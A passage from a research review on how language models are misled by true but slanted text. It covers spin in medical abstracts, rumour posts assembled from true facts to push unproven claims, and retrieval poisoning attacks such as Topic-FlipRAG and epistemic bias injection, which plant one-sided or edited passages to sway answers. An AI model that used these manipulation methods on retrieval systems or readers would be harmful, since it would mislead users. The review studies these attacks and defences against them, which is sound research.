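| OMGuard (8B, trained for this task) | 84% | 88% |

The smallest model missed more than half of the misleading previews even though the missing context was in its prompt. Reasoning before answering helped it find more of them but also made it flag many more harmless ones. For the largest model, reasoning only added false alarms. Li and colleagues' system, OMGuard, first writes out what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the article, then compares the two. An 8B model trained only on the labels found 75% of the misleading previews, so practice at explaining the difference seems to help. These scores would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the benchmark leaves out previews on which the two labelling models disagreed.

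### Detecting deception from wording alone

Missing facts are hard to find and weigh, so it would help if deceptive writing could be recognised by its style. Psychologists have proposed many signs of deception, including fewer words, fewer uses of "I", vaguer details and more negative emotion. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested these cues on arguments by people whose beliefs they knew. In two of their three collections, one German and one English, participants chose a statement they firmly believed, then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite. For example, someone who correctly believed that camels store fat in their humps would also argue that the humps store water. The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not it was factually correct.

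None of the cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections, which contain 2,803 texts in total. Some cues did correlate with deception in four older datasets, but weakly and inconsistently. One measure of how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in two of those datasets and with deception in the other two. Language models performed near chance on the new collections and labelled most texts truthful, and larger models had the same bias. When explaining their answers, the models often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, a mistake that would also help an accurate but misleading text pass as honest.

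The study doesn't show that misleading text can't be detected. Its participants wrote short arguments with little at stake, and nobody asked them to mislead by leaving something out. It also defines deception by what the writer believes, not by the effect on readers. A simpler reason to doubt that style is enough to detect half-truths is that a reader couldn't learn about the virus at the school from the wording of the café item.

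Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that earlier detectors succeeded by learning quirks in how researchers collected the data. BERT may have done the same when it scored 71.1% on English social media posts from the text alone. The real posts and the misinformation may differ in topic or origin, and a detector that relies on such differences could fail on a half-truth from an ordinary newspaper.

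## Spin in medical abstracts

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data warrant. In reports of clinical trials, the figures that would correct the misleading impression often appear in the same paragraph as the spin, whereas with other half-truths a fact-checker usually has to look elsewhere for the missing fact. Spun reports therefore test whether a model uses the figures in front of it or accepts the report's description of them.

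Most research on spin concerns the abstract. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite a finding that clinicians are 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than a full article. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, collected five estimates of how often spin appears in the abstracts of trials that had failed to show a significant benefit on their main outcome, ranging from 40% to 68%. In one set of wound-care trials, 74% of the papers reported at least one non-significant result in the main text, but only 28% of the abstracts did. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* still finds spin in 25 of 71 trials that began enrolling patients in 2015 or later.

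### One breast-cancer trial, two descriptions

A trial published in 2002 compared the drugs fulvestrant and anastrozole in 400 postmenopausal patients with advanced breast cancer. Its main outcome was time to progression, or how long patients went before their disease got worse. For a later experiment, researchers rewrote the trial's abstract without spin and replaced the drugs' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B".

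| | Original abstract | Rewritten abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression | A was "as effective as" B | A was "not more effective than" B |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective" and is an additional treatment option | A was not more effective |
| Time until treatment failed | Left out | 4.6 months with A, 3.3 with B (not significant) |
| Deaths | Left out | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
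| How long responses lasted, among patients who responded | 19.0 months with A, 10.8 with B | Left out |

Both versions report the same hazard ratio for time to progression, 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43). The hazard ratio compares how fast patients in the two groups got worse, and 0.92 means the rate was 8% lower with treatment A. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, here from 26% lower with treatment A to 14% higher. The P value means that if the drugs worked equally well, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 43% of such trials. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant only when P is below .05.

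The trial therefore did not show that treatment A delays progression for longer. It also did not show that the drugs are equivalent, because the interval includes differences that could matter to patients. A non-significant result can mean that a trial was too small. The width of the interval suggests that if treatment A did lower the rate of progression by 8%, a trial this precise would reach significance only about one time in eight.

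To show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, researchers decide in advance on the largest disadvantage they would accept, called the margin. They can claim "non-inferiority" only if the whole confidence interval is below that margin. The breast-cancer trial's interval had an upper limit of 1.14, so it would pass with a margin of 1.25 and fail with one of 1.10. Neither version of the abstract mentions a margin. According to Chiu and colleagues, several reviews found that the most common form of spin was to claim that two treatments were equally good because a trial designed to show that one was better had found no significant difference.

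"As effective as" has some basis in this trial, since the data suggest treatment A is unlikely to be much worse. Read literally, the rewritten version also goes slightly too far, because the data do not rule out a real advantage. The most exact wording would be that the trial did not show an advantage.

The original abstract's choice of results is harder to defend. Its most striking comparison, 19.0 months against 10.8, covers only the 17.5% of patients in each group whose tumours responded, about 70 people in all. Randomisation made the two full groups comparable, but it can't do the same for patients picked out by how they responded to treatment. (The rewritten version does keep a comparison of response duration across all patients, which significantly favoured treatment A.)

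### How clinicians read spun abstracts

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) reports an experiment on clinicians by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues. The researchers took 30 abstracts with spin, all from cancer trials whose main outcomes were not statistically significant, and wrote a neutral version of each that was within 25 words of the original length. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. Their main question was how likely the treatment being tested was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

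Clinicians' average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference of 0.71 has a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the measured one. Clinicians also rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

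These participants were unusually well prepared, since they had written trial reports, run trials or reviewed grant applications. Lay readers seem easier to sway. When patients and caregivers rated treatments described in health news stories, spin raised their ratings by about two points.

### Twenty-two models, three tasks

Yun and colleagues gave the same 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seven of the models specialised in medicine. Each model had to decide whether an abstract contained spin, answer the questions that the clinicians had answered, and summarise the abstract in plain language.

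On the first task, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 97%, or 58 of the 60 abstracts, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85%. Some models gave the same answer for every abstract. The medical models averaged 63%, about the same as general-purpose open models.

Better instructions may help models detect spin. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types, then tested it four times on 60 abstracts from the clinicians' experiment. The model caught all the spun abstracts and wrongly flagged 9% of the neutral ones.

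For the second task, Yun and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating of the neutral abstracts from its average rating of the spun ones. On the question about benefit to patients, the difference averaged 3.38 points across the models, nearly five times the clinicians' 0.71. It ranged from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B, which sometimes failed to give a valid rating, to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Every model's difference was larger than the clinicians', and all but BioMedGPT's were above the upper end of the clinicians' confidence interval.

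Some of this difference is reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract can contain different facts, as the breast-cancer pair does, and even a careful reader might rate them a little differently. There is also no correct rating to compare the answers with. But none of the trials had shown a significant benefit on its main outcome, and it's hard to see how a change of wording and emphasis could justify more than three points on a ten-point scale.

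### Recognising spin without allowing for it

The most important result, from comparing the first two tasks, is that models can recognise spin and still be swayed by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised spin almost perfectly when asked about it, yet spin raised its ratings of benefit by 2.50 points. Yun and colleagues found that the six models that detected spin with more than 80% accuracy were still generally more susceptible to it than the clinicians, so a failure to recognise spin can't be the main reason these models were susceptible.

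A likely reason is the difference between the prompts. The detection prompt defined spin and gave examples, such as emphasising a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients. The rating prompt did not mention spin. It described the study as published in a peer-reviewed journal and asked for a number with no explanation. The model was therefore not told to compare the conclusion with the main result, and could not write out such a comparison before giving its rating.

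A similar gap appeared in MisleadQA, where models sometimes used a passage to answer a question wrongly and then recognized that it didn't apply. The later section on rating news outlets describes another gap, between rating a source and using the rating. A good score on a spin-detection test therefore doesn't show that a model will read a spun abstract sensibly when someone asks whether a treatment works, and people who ask that rarely ask the model to check for spin first.

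### Spin in plain-language summaries

For the third task, the models summarised each abstract for a ten-year-old or so (the prompt mentioned a "fifth grader"). Three models then rated the treatment from the summaries alone. These are their average differences between the spun and neutral versions:

| Model giving the ratings | From the abstracts | From the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
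| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

Spin had almost the same effect after summarising as before. Changing the vocabulary and cutting most of the statistics did not remove the slant, apparently because the slant also depends on which results come first and which ones the conclusion mentions.

In one example, OpenBioLLM summarised a neutral and a spun abstract of a trial in 359 patients with brain tumours. Its summary of the neutral abstract included side effects and ended with the finding that treatment A was no better than observation for most outcomes. Its summary of the spun abstract also included the finding that treatment A had not improved survival or independence, but it omitted side effects and ended with the lower risk of the tumours returning. Both summaries may be accurate, but they leave a reader with different impressions.

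Summaries of spun abstracts can also contradict themselves. Summarising the abstract of a leukaemia drug trial, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived". A few sentences later, it described using the drug as "a good thing for survival".

Yun and colleagues did not ask human readers to rate the summaries. The differences also depended more on which model rated a summary than on which model wrote it, so they partly measure the rating models' own susceptibility to spin. How much the summaries would mislead a patient is still unknown.

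Models can also overstate results on their own. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. *Faithful by Design* (2026) likewise suggests that models tend to present trial results favourably. A summary of a spun abstract may therefore add the model's exaggeration to the author's.

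### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of spin on ratings. In the first, the prompt defined spin, labelled the abstract as spun or not spun, and asked for more scepticism if it was spun. The label was either the correct one or the model's own answer from the detection task. In the second, a single prompt asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then to rate the treatment in light of that decision, with scepticism toward spun abstracts.

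They later repeated the tests on 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions of these abstracts, and no clinicians rated them. The table shows how much spin raised the benefit rating on average.

| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rating, with the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
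| Rating, with the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Detection and rating in one prompt | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than for cancer |
| Clinicians, rating only | 0.71 | Not tested |

On the cancer abstracts, the combined prompt removed about two-thirds of the effect, more than supplying the correct label did. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it cut the difference from 2.50 to 0.87, close to the clinicians' figure. For Med42 70B, a medical model, the difference fell only from 4.83 to 3.60.

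In the other fields, the models' own labels made no difference to the benefit ratings. Detection was less accurate on these abstracts, at 60% on average, so many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4o may also have left some spin in its neutral versions, which would make the pairs more alike and could explain why the initial effect was smaller.

It isn't clear why the combined prompt works. Yun and colleagues found that it helped even models that were poor at detecting spin, which suggests that correct detection isn't the whole explanation. The request for scepticism may lower ratings in general. In one cancer-screening example, GPT-4o Mini rated the spun abstract 7 and the neutral one 3 with the ordinary prompt. With the correct label, the ratings fell to 6 and 2, so the gap stayed the same. With the combined prompt, they were 4 and 2. AlpaCare 7B began to rate spun abstracts 1.29 points lower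 than neutral ones.

A smaller effect of spin therefore doesn't always mean that a model judged the abstracts better. A model that rated every abstract 2 would show no effect. The experiment also included no trials that clearly succeeded on their main outcome, so it can't show whether the sceptical prompts would make models underrate treatments that work. That risk is real, because a warning in MisleadQA reduced correct answers as well as wrong ones.

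### Newer models and full papers

The main experiment used 30 trials from one field of medicine, some of them more than twenty years old. The human ratings date from 2014, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. The researchers masked the treatments' names, but the original abstracts have long been public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. No published study appears to have repeated the rating experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, or on full papers.

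The closest test of newer models used a simpler task. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether 250 cancer trials had met their main goal. Given the title and abstract, the models were right 96% to 97% of the time. They mistook about two to four of the 104 unsuccessful trials for successes. When Windisch reversed the reported result in each abstract, the models nearly always answered according to the altered text.

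These models can clearly find a trial's main result when asked for it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already detect spin when asked, and spin still affected its ratings. Newer models may do better, particularly if they reason before answering, but finding out would require running the rating experiment on them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt, because it found that models tend to overreact to individual biological results.

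A model's judgement also depends on which part of the abstract it sees. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) tested o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, on the same 250 trials. It was 97% accurate with the title and full abstract and 92% accurate with the conclusions alone. o1 judged ten unsuccessful trials to be successful when it saw only the conclusions, but not when it saw the whole abstract. In six of these, the conclusions did not mention the main outcome. In two others, o1 had confused the new treatment with the comparison treatment, which points to unclear writing at most. Koechli and colleagues suggest that editors could use such mismatches to find conclusions that need another look.

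A model given the full paper would have more to check, but it would also have to notice what the paper leaves out. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tests models against a standard checklist for trial reports and concludes that they are good at finding what a report includes but very poor at detecting omissions.

Some spin can be detected only by comparing the full paper with the trial's original plan. Authors may replace the outcome they had planned to measure with one that turned out better, without disclosing the change. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested small open models on one step of that comparison, deciding whether a planned and a reported outcome match. For example, a report on "pain" alone does not match a plan to measure both pain and knee movement.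 A vote among three models reached an F1 of 0.78 at recognising matches. Earlier BERT models trained for the task had scored 0.87 to 0.90, although on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

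## True posts arranged to suggest an unproven story

Language models fill gaps between true statements much as readers of the Harbour Café item do when they blame the new owner for the illness. In *Lying with Truths* (January 2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues gave models series of true social media posts that hinted at a claim without stating it, and the models usually accepted the claim. Later that year, in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues added experiments on why models accept such claims and tested a defence.

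### How a hint becomes evidence

One of the claims is that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. The posts mentioned Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death, but none identified the first victim. A model accepted the claim on the grounds that the timeline suggested an "early encounter", treating Merabet's early mention as evidence that he died first. The attackers killed journalists inside the building before they killed him.

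Another claim is that a gunman was holding 13 hostages in a Sydney café. Some posts described the hostages, and one counted 13 people. The model took this as the number of hostages, although the posts did not establish that everyone counted was a hostage. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) reports that the gunman had taken ten customers and eight employees hostage.

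Few texts spell out every connection, so readers have to guess, and most of their guesses are right. The model errs when it treats its guess about how the posts fit together as something the posts reported. Hu and colleagues call this error narrative overfitting. Their method for producing such posts, Generative Montage, is an automated form of paltering. It is named after film editing, where the surrounding shots can change the emotion that viewers see in the same neutral face.

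### Fourteen models and six events

The claims come from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about breaking news. Hu and colleagues adapted it into the CoPHEME benchmark, which covers the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege, the protests in Ferguson, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view in 2015. The benchmark has 1,090 rumours as target claims and 4,950 factual items to build posts from.

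Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini produced the posts for each claim. The first selected material and wrote a draft, and the second divided the draft into short posts and arranged them. The third checked the posts against the source material and sent drafts back if they contained anything invented or did not suggest the claim strongly enough.

The researchers then tested 14 models as readers. Each model first read the posts without knowing the target claim, and reported what it took to be the main point and how confident it was. After that, it saw the target claim and judged whether the posts supported it. Each model did this five times per claim.

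Twelve of the 14 models accepted the claims in more than 65% of runs. The average was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open-weight ones. Newer models often did better. The rate for Anthropic's small Claude models fell from 91.5% (Claude 3 Haiku) to 76.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and then 42.4% (Claude 4.5 Haiku), and GPT-4.1's rate was 65.9%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from October 2025, is the most recent model in the test, so these rates probably overstate the problem for the strongest current systems.

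On the Charlie Hebdo claims, acceptance was 77.0% with the full method and 26.8% with a single model and one prompt. Acceptance was 69.7% without the step that arranges the posts and 63.5% without the checking and revision, so the order of the posts mattered less than revision. The single-prompt version also made fewer calls to the model, which may explain some of its lower acceptance.

In the January paper *Lying with Truths*, Hu and colleagues concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. The later study has almost the same table of results for the 14 models, but concludes only that reasoning did not prevent the errors. When the researchers told two small models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo claims, acceptance rose by 3.1 and 6.8 points, which is weak evidence about large models trained to reason.

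The figure of 1,090 claims may count Twitter threads rather than distinct rumours, and several threads can repeat one rumour. It equals the number of threads about these six events that PHEME labels false or unverified, according to the counts in *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018). The acceptance rates suggest a much smaller number of claims. With 126 claims about Putin, each model would have given 630 answers, but the rates for ten of the 14 models are exact multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be with six claims and 30 answers. The rates for the other events follow the same pattern and suggest about 158 claims in total, which is also the number of distinct rumours in the researchers' later tests. An effect this large would still be clear with 158 claims, but the individual rates are less precise than they look.

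### Unproven claims and false ones

A model that accepts a rumour hasn't necessarily come to believe something false. Zubiaga and colleagues, who created PHEME, define a rumour as a circulating story that nobody has yet verified and that may turn out to be true. Journalists grouped the tweets into stories and, once the facts had become clearer, labelled each story true, false or unverified. Hu and colleagues took their targets from the false and unverified groups:

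| Event | Threads labelled false | Threads labelled unverified | Average acceptance, 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 116 | 149 | 74% |
| Sydney | 86 | 54 | 79% |
| Ferguson | 8 | 266 | 67% |
| Ottawa | 72 | 69 | 79% |
| Germanwings | 111 | 33 | 63% |
| Putin | 9 | 117 | 52% |

In total, 402 threads are false and 688 (63%) are unverified, meaning the journalists could not establish whether the rumour was true. *Lying with Truths* still calls all the targets "fabricated" and marks all six of its worked examples as false. The later study drops those markings and describes the result as acceptance of unsupported claims, which fits the data better.

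Even "unsupported" may be too strong for some of the claims. The question was whether the posts supported the claim, and the only possible answers were true and false. But evidence can support a claim without proving it. If *F* is the set of posts and *h* the claim, the posts support *h* in the weak sense whenever

P(*h* | *F*) > P(*h*)

and they prove it only when P(*h* | *F*) is close to 1. The method deliberately produces posts that satisfy the first condition and not the second. A model that considered the claim likely but unproven had no way to say so.

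In the Ottawa example, the claim is that the suspect was a convert to Islam, and the posts mention reports that he had converted. Answering "true" seems reasonable, at least for a reader who has only the posts. The answer in the Merabet example is more clearly a mistake, because nothing in the posts was about the order of deaths.

Hu and colleagues also report that models were often highly confident when they accepted a claim. But the models stated their confidence in their own summary of the posts, before they had seen the claim. A model could be sure of its summary and unsure about the claim, so the figures don't show how firmly the models believed the claims.

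### What the models already knew

The six events were widely reported in 2014 and 2015, so a model might accept a rumour because it remembers it from training, whatever the posts say. To test this, Hu and colleagues compared answers with and without the posts, and replaced the names of people, places and organisations with invented ones. Three small models judged 158 rumours:

| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
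|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone, real names | 5.8% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Posts, real names | 57.2% | 60.3% | 89.0% |
| The same posts, invented names | 57.2% | 59.1% | 87.8% |
| New posts, written from material with invented names | 36.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% |

The models rarely accepted a claim without being given the posts, and changing the names in the posts made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the models accepted the claims because of the posts and that familiar names had little effect.

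The last row is harder to explain. Posts that GPT-4.1-mini wrote from anonymised material were clearly less persuasive, even after the researchers put the real names back. GPT-4.1-mini may have used its own knowledge of the events when it wrote the original posts, since it recognised the event behind 44.5% of the original claims but only 5.5% of the anonymised ones. The new posts may also have differed by chance, because the researchers produced them in a separate batch. Acceptance was still 37% to 64%, far above the rates without posts, so the effect does not depend on famous events.

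### Voting and a judge model

A common way to reduce errors is to ask several copies of a model and take the majority answer. Hu and colleagues counted a claim as accepted if at least three of the five copies accepted it. The acceptance rate was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model family.

Voting can't fix an error that most of the voters make. If each of five copies accepts a claim with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a majority accepts it is

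10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.7 this is 84%, so voting would make the problem worse. In the experiment, majorities accepted claims about as often as single copies did, which suggests that the copies mostly found the same stories convincing. They had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence about the event.

The researchers also gave the posts and all five reports, with their explanations, to another model that acted as a judge. The judge accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the claims. It sometimes overruled the others, as in the Ottawa example, where four of the five copies accepted the claim and the judge rejected it.

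The judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had accepted 76.8% of the claims when tested as a reader. It also received five explanations, most of which presumably supported the claim. The experiment shows that a susceptible judge with no further evidence is a poor safeguard. A stronger judge, or one that could look up the order of deaths at Charlie Hebdo, might do much better.

### A post's influence and the support it gives

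If a single post does most of the misleading, a system might find it and remove it. Hu and colleagues tested this on 223 sets of posts about 37 claims, chosen because they had already misled another model. They measured a model's belief in a claim by its log-odds,

*m* = ln(P(true) / P(false))

and a post's pull by how much *m* rose when the model read that post alone, compared with reading no posts. For six open-weight models, they removed the post with the strongest pull and compared the result with removing another post at random.

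Removing the strongest post lowered *m* by an average of 2.73 more than removing a random post, though the difference ranged from 0.08 for the smallest DeepSeek model to 7.71 for Qwen2.5-14B. It changed the answer from true to false in 15.5% of all cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. Because the models had initially accepted about 60% of the claims, removing the strongest post reversed roughly a quarter of the acceptances, and the remaining posts were enough to sustain the rest.

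The strongest posts also had no consistent effect when the researchers inserted them into ordinary reports of the same event. The average change in *m* was 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. A post that says Merabet was at the scene is harmless in most accounts of the attack, and becomes misleading only when the posts around it make his arrival look like the start of the killing.

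A post that strongly influences readers isn't necessarily misleading, since good evidence should also change a reader's mind. To separate a post's influence from the support it gives a conclusion, Hu and colleagues created artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. In one type of world, events happen in a fixed order. Posts stating that A came before B and that B came before C together prove that A came before C, but the first post alone doesn't.

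The researchers had noticed that in misleading sets about real events, some posts had much more influence than others, while posts in ordinary reports were more alike. This unevenness looked like a possible warning sign, so in the artificial worlds they set an alarm for it that went off for only 10% of sets of short, plain statements. It went off for 73% to 100% of the misleading stories, but also for 81% to 100% of stories whose posts proved the claim, and almost as often for stories made from randomly chosen facts. The alarm was apparently responding to facts being told as a story, whether or not they proved anything.

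### Grounded Monitor

The defence that Hu and colleagues propose, Grounded Monitor, therefore ignores the reader's reaction and checks what each post establishes. GPT-4.1-mini compares every post with the target claim and decides whether the post would prove the claim if accurate, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant. For *n* posts, of which *g* prove the claim, *a* suggest it and *u* count against it, the monitor calculates how strongly they promote the claim:

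*s* = (*g* + *a* − *u*) / ⌈*n*/2⌉

The brackets mean that *n*/2 is rounded up, and *s* is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The monitor issues a warning if *s* is at least 0.5 and no post proves the claim.

Suppose the claim is that an airport has closed, and six posts describe delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers. All six suggest a closure and none proves it, so *s* is 1 and the monitor issues a warning. If one of the posts instead quotes an official notice of the closure, the monitor issues no warning.

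The warning tells the model that the claim is unverified and that it should answer "uncertain" instead of "true". Hu and colleagues tested it with four small models on the 158 rumours and on 80 true claims, for which they had produced posts the same way. An answer counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. The monitor raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original posts and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with the anonymised ones.

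These gains are less impressive than they sound because rumours make up about two-thirds of the test, so a model that never accepted anything would score 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the anonymised posts, and all four scored lower on the original posts. The models could also answer "uncertain" only when they had the monitor, so some of the improvement may come from that option alone.

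The monitor also warns about many true claims. It found a post that proved the claim for only 38.8% of them, compared with 6.3% of the rumours. The posts promoted true claims and rumours about equally strongly, with an average *s* of 0.89 and 0.90, so between 39% and 61% of the true claims must have triggered a warning. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets and only 4.4% of sets of random posts about the same event, but this comparison was easy because random posts rarely have much to do with the claim.

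The monitor evaluates posts one at a time, which is part of the problem. Two altitude readings from the same aircraft can together prove that it descended rapidly, although neither does so alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check such chains of evidence step by step.

A related weakness is that the scoring rewards models for accepting true claims even when the posts don't prove them. Few of the true claims had a post that proved them, possibly because the method for producing posts leaves out source items that state the target claim outright. For the rest, "uncertain" could be the right answer given the evidence and still count as an error. Outside a benchmark, that answer could be useful, and Hu and colleagues propose treating it as a request for a person to check the claim.

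## One-sided passages planted in a retrieval database

Hu and colleagues' rumour posts misled models through the connections they suggested. A set of passages can also mislead by giving only one side of an argument, even if each passage would be fair in a debate. Retrieval-augmented generation is vulnerable to this because the model usually answers from a handful of passages. Someone who gets enough passages from one side among them can sway the answer without writing anything false.

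### Topic-FlipRAG

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on whole topics instead of single questions. The attacker picks a position, such as that people should become vegetarian, and tries to move the answers to many related questions toward it. The attacker doesn't need access to the inner workings of the retrieval system or the language model, but must be able to edit documents the system already uses, as someone might edit a Wikipedia entry. The edits make the documents match more of the likely questions, and a short string of added words raises their similarity scores further.

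The researchers used more than 80 topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on both sides of an issue. The attack raised the share of passages on the attacker's side, among the three retrieved for each question, by 16 to 26 percentage points, depending on the side and the retrieval model. The researchers scored the answers as 0 (opposed), 1 (neutral) or 2 (in favour). With the most vulnerable retrieval model, the attack changed answers by about 0.49 points on average. But answers varied by about 0.24 points even without the attack, so the attack itself accounts for about 0.25 points, or an eighth of the scale.

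To see whether this affects people, Gong and colleagues had 54 students question a chatbot about two topics. Half of the students used a version with edited documents. On a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour), that half rated vegetarianism 0.61 on average, and the other half rated it 0.45. On space colonisation, where the edits favoured the opponents, the averages were 0.59 with the edited documents and 0.76 without them. These are large differences after three rounds of questions per topic. But each group had only 27 students, and the comparison uses only ratings given after the students had used the chatbot, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

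Some supporting evidence comes from search engines. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, found that people's opinions moved toward the side listed first in the results. The effect was statistically significant only in the 118 trials in which participants opened at least one result.

### Planting new passages

Epistemic bias injection, an attack that researchers first described in December 2025, only requires publishing new passages where a retrieval system will collect them, such as on a blog. The attacker doesn't need to edit documents already in the database, which most outsiders can't do. The passages have to be highly relevant to the user's question, lean clearly to one side, and avoid false statements and odd wording that a filter might catch. Once the system retrieves them, they displace passages with other views.

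*Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025) describes a cruder attack, which planted documents that promoted stereotypes about age, race, gender and disability. The planted documents raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped option about older people from 20% to 90%. But they cited invented studies, which checking the references could expose. The attacker also altered the vectors that the system uses to find documents, which an ordinary web author can't do.

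The reported rates are mostly multiples of one-fifteenth or one-twentieth, which suggests that each test used only 15 to 20 questions. Wang and colleagues also tried a defence that adds random noise to the question's vector and tells the model to be fair. With this defence, between 0% and 67% of answers to the gender questions were still stereotyped, depending on the model and how the question was framed.

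### The polarization score

The polarization score used to study epistemic bias injection measures which side a passage is on. It is calculated from a vector representing the passage. In the experiments, the attacker gets this vector from a different embedding model than the one the retrieval system uses to find passages, because an outsider wouldn't know which model the system uses.

First, a language model writes several short articles that answer the same question from different viewpoints. An embedding model converts each article into a vector. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the direction in which these vectors differ most, called the first principal component. Because the articles share a subject but disagree about it, this direction will often correspond to stance. The score of a passage is its position along that direction. In the standard version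 of the method, this is

PS(*d*) = (*E*(*d*) − *μ*) · *u*

where *E*(*d*) is the vector of passage *d*, *μ* is the average vector of the articles and *u* is the first principal component, scaled to length 1. Passages on opposite sides should get scores with opposite signs, although the method doesn't determine which side is positive.

The designers define epistemic bias as the change in the retrieved passages' average score when planted passages replace some of them. They measure the bias in an answer as the change in the answer's own score. For example, if a system retrieves five passages with scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, their average is 0. Replacing the first two with planted passages that score 2 raises the average to 1.1, so the epistemic bias is 1.1. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and real scores lie between −1 and 1.

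This definition compares what the system retrieves with and without the planted passages, so, like a comparison of two reports of one event, it doesn't require a neutral text.

The score seems to measure stance. When GPT-5.2 labelled the stance of 350 passages, the rank correlation between its labels and the scores was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both put the passages in the same order. This doesn't show how well the score would match human judgement.

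Ziems and colleagues had introduced a similar score in 2024 and tested it with 124 embedding models. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote eight articles, four on each side, and the researchers checked whether the sign of the score separated the two sides. The best embedding model put 95% of the articles on the correct side and the worst 73%. The researchers matched signs to sides in whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so random scores would have reached about 64%. The experiments on epistemic bias injection use the best embedding model from this test. Real web pages may be harder to separate, because they were much less polarised than GPT-3.5's articles.

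A single score between two extremes also can't represent every debate. Supporters of nuclear power, wind power and natural gas, for example, disagree in more than one way. Ziems and colleagues suggest using several directions for such questions.

### From passages to answers

The main experiment used 452 questions on controversial topics and 4,662 web pages that Ziems and colleagues had collected from Google's top results. (The attack's designers describe them as Wikipedia pages.) The researchers planted one, five or ten passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages to answer from. With ten planted passages and no defence, nearly all five retrieved passages were planted ones.

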